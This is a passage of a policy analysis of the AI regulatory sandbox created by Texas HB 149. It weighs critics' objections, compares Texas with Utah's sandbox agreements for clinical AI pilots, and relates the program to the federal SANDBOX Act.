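Texas Policy Research, a think tank that favors limited government, urged lawmakers to vote against the bill unless they amended it. Its analysis, *HB 149*, objects to a two-year cost of about $25 million and 20 new state jobs, and calls the sandbox "a nod toward flexibility" within a larger expansion of state power. Its later article, *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI*, describes the sandbox as "buried within a centralized enforcement regime".

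This is mostly an objection to the rest of HB 149. The group proposed ten amendments, including a review of the council by 2030 and lighter rules for small businesses, and none of them would have changed the sandbox. Its analysis of the program is also unreliable, since it wrongly states that the House committee's version omitted the sandbox and then discusses the sandbox as part of that version.

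Only about a third of the cost was for the sandbox, which DIR does not have to open until the Legislature funds it. The group repeated its objection in 2026 in Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*, which attributes much of the cost to the council. However, the Legislative Budget Board expected that administering the council would require no new money.

The objection would be stronger if it were based on cost per participant. At DIR's full estimate of about $4.1 million a year, a sandbox with seven companies would cost roughly $580,000 a year per company. That might be worth paying if the tests helped lawmakers fix a bad licensing rule, but it would be a lot for a few lightly supervised product trials.

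### Who bears the harm

Kevin Welch, president of the digital-rights group EFF-Austin, liked HB 149's focus on real harms but told The Texas Tribune that the law's ban on private lawsuits left it without "teeth". Dunmoyer pointed out in the same article that Texans could complain to the attorney general through a new online portal.

The portal would be little help to someone harmed in the sandbox. Section 552.102 of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* creates it for complaints under Chapter 552, which contains TRAIGA's own prohibitions, but the waived rules would come from other laws. The attorney general also could not bring charges over a waived rule.

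Welch was criticizing the whole act. No named critic seems to have applied the point to the sandbox, although it may be strongest there, because customers in a test would lose the protection of the waived rule and an ordinary injury lawsuit might be their only remedy. Winning would not help much if the company had no money, and Chapter 553 does not require participants to carry insurance.

Supporters could reply that DIR and the applicable agency can refuse any applicant without insurance, and that a licensing rule can do harm by keeping a useful service off the market. Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on officials thinking to ask about insurance.

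The public may also struggle to judge how a test went, because DIR must keep participants' sensitive information confidential. Companies have a fair reason to want this, since few would describe an unreleased product to the state if competitors could read the description. But a participant's name, the rules Texas waived and the safeguards it required are not obviously trade secrets. DIR could probably publish all three, though the chapter does not require it to.

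### Whether companies have a reason to apply

Lawyers have noted that TRAIGA demands little of private companies. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes the sandbox as having "limited safe harbors" and the act's duties as few and narrow. Ferraro and Saber, who called the safe harbor shallow, expected regulators to review many companies under the act but punish few.

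Protection from an unlikely punishment has little value, and to get it a participant would have to file quarterly reports and get approval from at least one regulator. Companies might therefore stay away, although neither firm's lawyers went on to argue this.

Business lobbying offers some support for this view. In *AI Legislation Heads for Senate Floor*, the Texas Civil Justice League, which works on civil liability, objected at length to the bill's penalties and the attorney general's powers but mentioned the sandbox only in a one-line summary.

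The reply is that the valuable relief is from licensing law, and Utah provides evidence for this. Utah's AI laws also require fairly little of most private companies, mainly that they disclose when customers are dealing with AI. Companies have joined its sandbox anyway, and all seven participants named below work in health care. The objection therefore seems right about most AI companies but wrong about the few whose products do work that the state reserves for licensed people.

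### What Utah's sandbox has produced

The lobbying firm MultiState called the Texas program similar to Utah's in *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor*. The two have similar aims, but Utah's has been running since 2024. The Utah Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May of that year, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office negotiates a separate "regulatory mitigation agreement" with each company, and the head of the agency that regulates the company's field must also sign it.

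The first agreement came about seven months later, with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence regulatory mitigation agreement with ElizaChat*, the company had to create a procedure for referring severe cases to trusted adults. In return, it got 30 days to correct the app if the app strayed into conversations that only a licensed therapist may have. This correction period is much narrower than a waiver of the licensing law.

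The office's list of clinical pilots and JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* together name seven companies that have signed agreements since 2024.

| Company | What its AI does |
|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Supports teenagers' mental health |
| Dentacor | Helps diagnose certain dental conditions |
| Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI | Renew existing prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes treatments for the skin |
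| Expect Fitness | Assesses patients and guides physical therapy exercises |

The prescription-renewal pilots begin with a physician reviewing every refill before it reaches a pharmacist. Doctronic can move each group of medicines to lighter review after it has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has agreed. The lists of permitted medicines range from about 20 to about 200, and none includes a controlled substance.

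After individual review ends, a licensed physician's name stays on each prescription, and physicians set the protocol that the AI follows. Texas could use the same arrangement for the blood-pressure company in the earlier example. This might satisfy the federal requirement for a licensed prescriber without making a doctor approve each renewal, although a court could disagree.

Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its AI can start a new treatment, though only for mild acne and only with pre-approved topical medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy usually approves clinical pilots in stages. Clinicians first review the AI's decisions before they take effect, and the AI must agree with them at a set rate before it moves to lighter monitoring.

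On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic. Officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the state's AI office. The office has tightened Doctronic's agreement by removing two medicines and applying the 250-prescription test to each group instead of the total. It is unclear whether the letter prompted those changes.

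Utah's medical board could object to Doctronic's pilot but not block it, because the required approval came from the state's Division of Professional Licensing. In Texas, the Medical Board issues licences itself and would probably have a veto, so a similar pilot might never have started. A veto could protect patients from a bad test, but it could also protect doctors from competition, since they have a professional interest in who may prescribe.

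Utah's experience shows that a state AI sandbox can attract companies and agree on detailed terms with them. It is much weaker evidence that the products are safe or that the tests improve the law. Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025, but too soon after the ElizaChat agreement for the pilot to have contributed much evidence.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) counts more than 50 jurisdictions that have introduced financial sandboxes since Britain's. This popularity does not prove that sandboxes work either, because governments can copy a policy without knowing its effects.

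### How Texas compares with Utah

Utah's rules come from its original 2024 law and Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which took effect in May 2026.

| | Texas | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | DIR and any applicable agency approve an application, but nobody has a clear duty to negotiate waivers | The company, the AI office and the regulating agency sign an agreement |
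| List of waived rules | Not required | Required in the agreement |
| Length | Up to 36 months, with no fixed limit on extensions | Up to 12 months, with at most two 12-month extensions |
| Safeguards | The applicant proposes a plan for limiting harm | The agreement must specify safeguards and limits on use |
| Checks | Quarterly reports from the participant | Regular audits by the office, plus monthly reports in the prescription pilots |
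| Early end | The council or an agency may recommend removal on set grounds | The office may end the agreement at any time, for any reason |
| What the public can see | No publication rule beyond DIR's annual report to lawmakers | Signed agreements and an annual report to lawmakers |

Both states can let a company test for three years, but a Utah company has to request two extensions to test that long. This gives officials two points at which to end a disappointing test. Doctronic reached the first when its initial term expired in October 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the office extended the term.

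Utah's written agreements also make its safeguards much easier to enforce. A company that prescribes a medicine not on its list has clearly broken the terms. A Texas participant might have only its own mitigation plan to follow, and Chapter 553 does not make breaking that plan a ground for removal.

Utah's published agreements show which measures a company must report each month, but the office does not promise to publish the monthly reports. A member of the public may have to file a records request to see them.

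Texas's design has the advantage of giving companies more certainty. A company in Utah could build its business around an agreement and lose that agreement the next day. Utah's approach also takes a lot of work, since most clinical applicants go through several rounds of revisions, and a bigger state with more applicants could struggle to keep up.

DIR could probably copy most of the Utah model without new legislation. It could refuse to approve any test until the company signed a written agreement that listed the waived rules, required insurance and allowed audits.

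### The federal SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to create a similar program for federal rules. Lawfare explained that companies could ask agencies to waive particular regulations and guidance documents, and could appeal if an agency refused. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that the White House science office could overrule the agency, that a request would be approved if the agency did not respond within 90 days, and that waivers could last up to 10 years.

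In September 2026, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner renewed the criticism in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published by the Center for American Progress. They argue mainly that the bill uses innovation as cover for broad federal deregulation through an unprecedented mechanism.

The criticism that the program is too broad partly applies to Texas. Outside TRAIGA's core duties and prohibitions, Texas could in principle waive almost any state rule related to a test. But no Texas official can overrule an agency that refuses a waiver, which makes sweeping deregulation much less likely. The criticism that the program is novel does not apply, because Utah had signed its first agreement before Capriglione filed either of his bills.

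Public Citizen's objection to automatic approval does not apply to Texas, which has the opposite problem. Its agencies have no deadline and could leave an application unanswered indefinitely.

Some other criticisms of the federal bill apply better to Texas. The Writers Guild of America objected that applicants rather than regulators would lead the risk assessments. Texas applicants would also write their own benefit assessments and plans for limiting harm, although the agencies could reject them. The guild also thought a decade was far longer than any pilot needs. Texas's 36 months is more reasonable, but repeated extensions could lengthen it to a decade.

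Goodwin (2025), in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, warned that exemptions for individual companies invite political favors, especially when the public cannot see how officials grant them. Texas is open to the same criticism because it has no approval criteria and no duty to publish waivers. The Legislature assigned the Texas AI Council to evaluate regulatory capture, including undue influence by technology companies, but the council had no members as of August 2026.

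According to IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*, Cruz argued that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that people using AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. That defense would be harder to make for Texas, where the protection covers any waived "law or regulation" and could therefore stop the state from enforcing statutes as well as agency rules.
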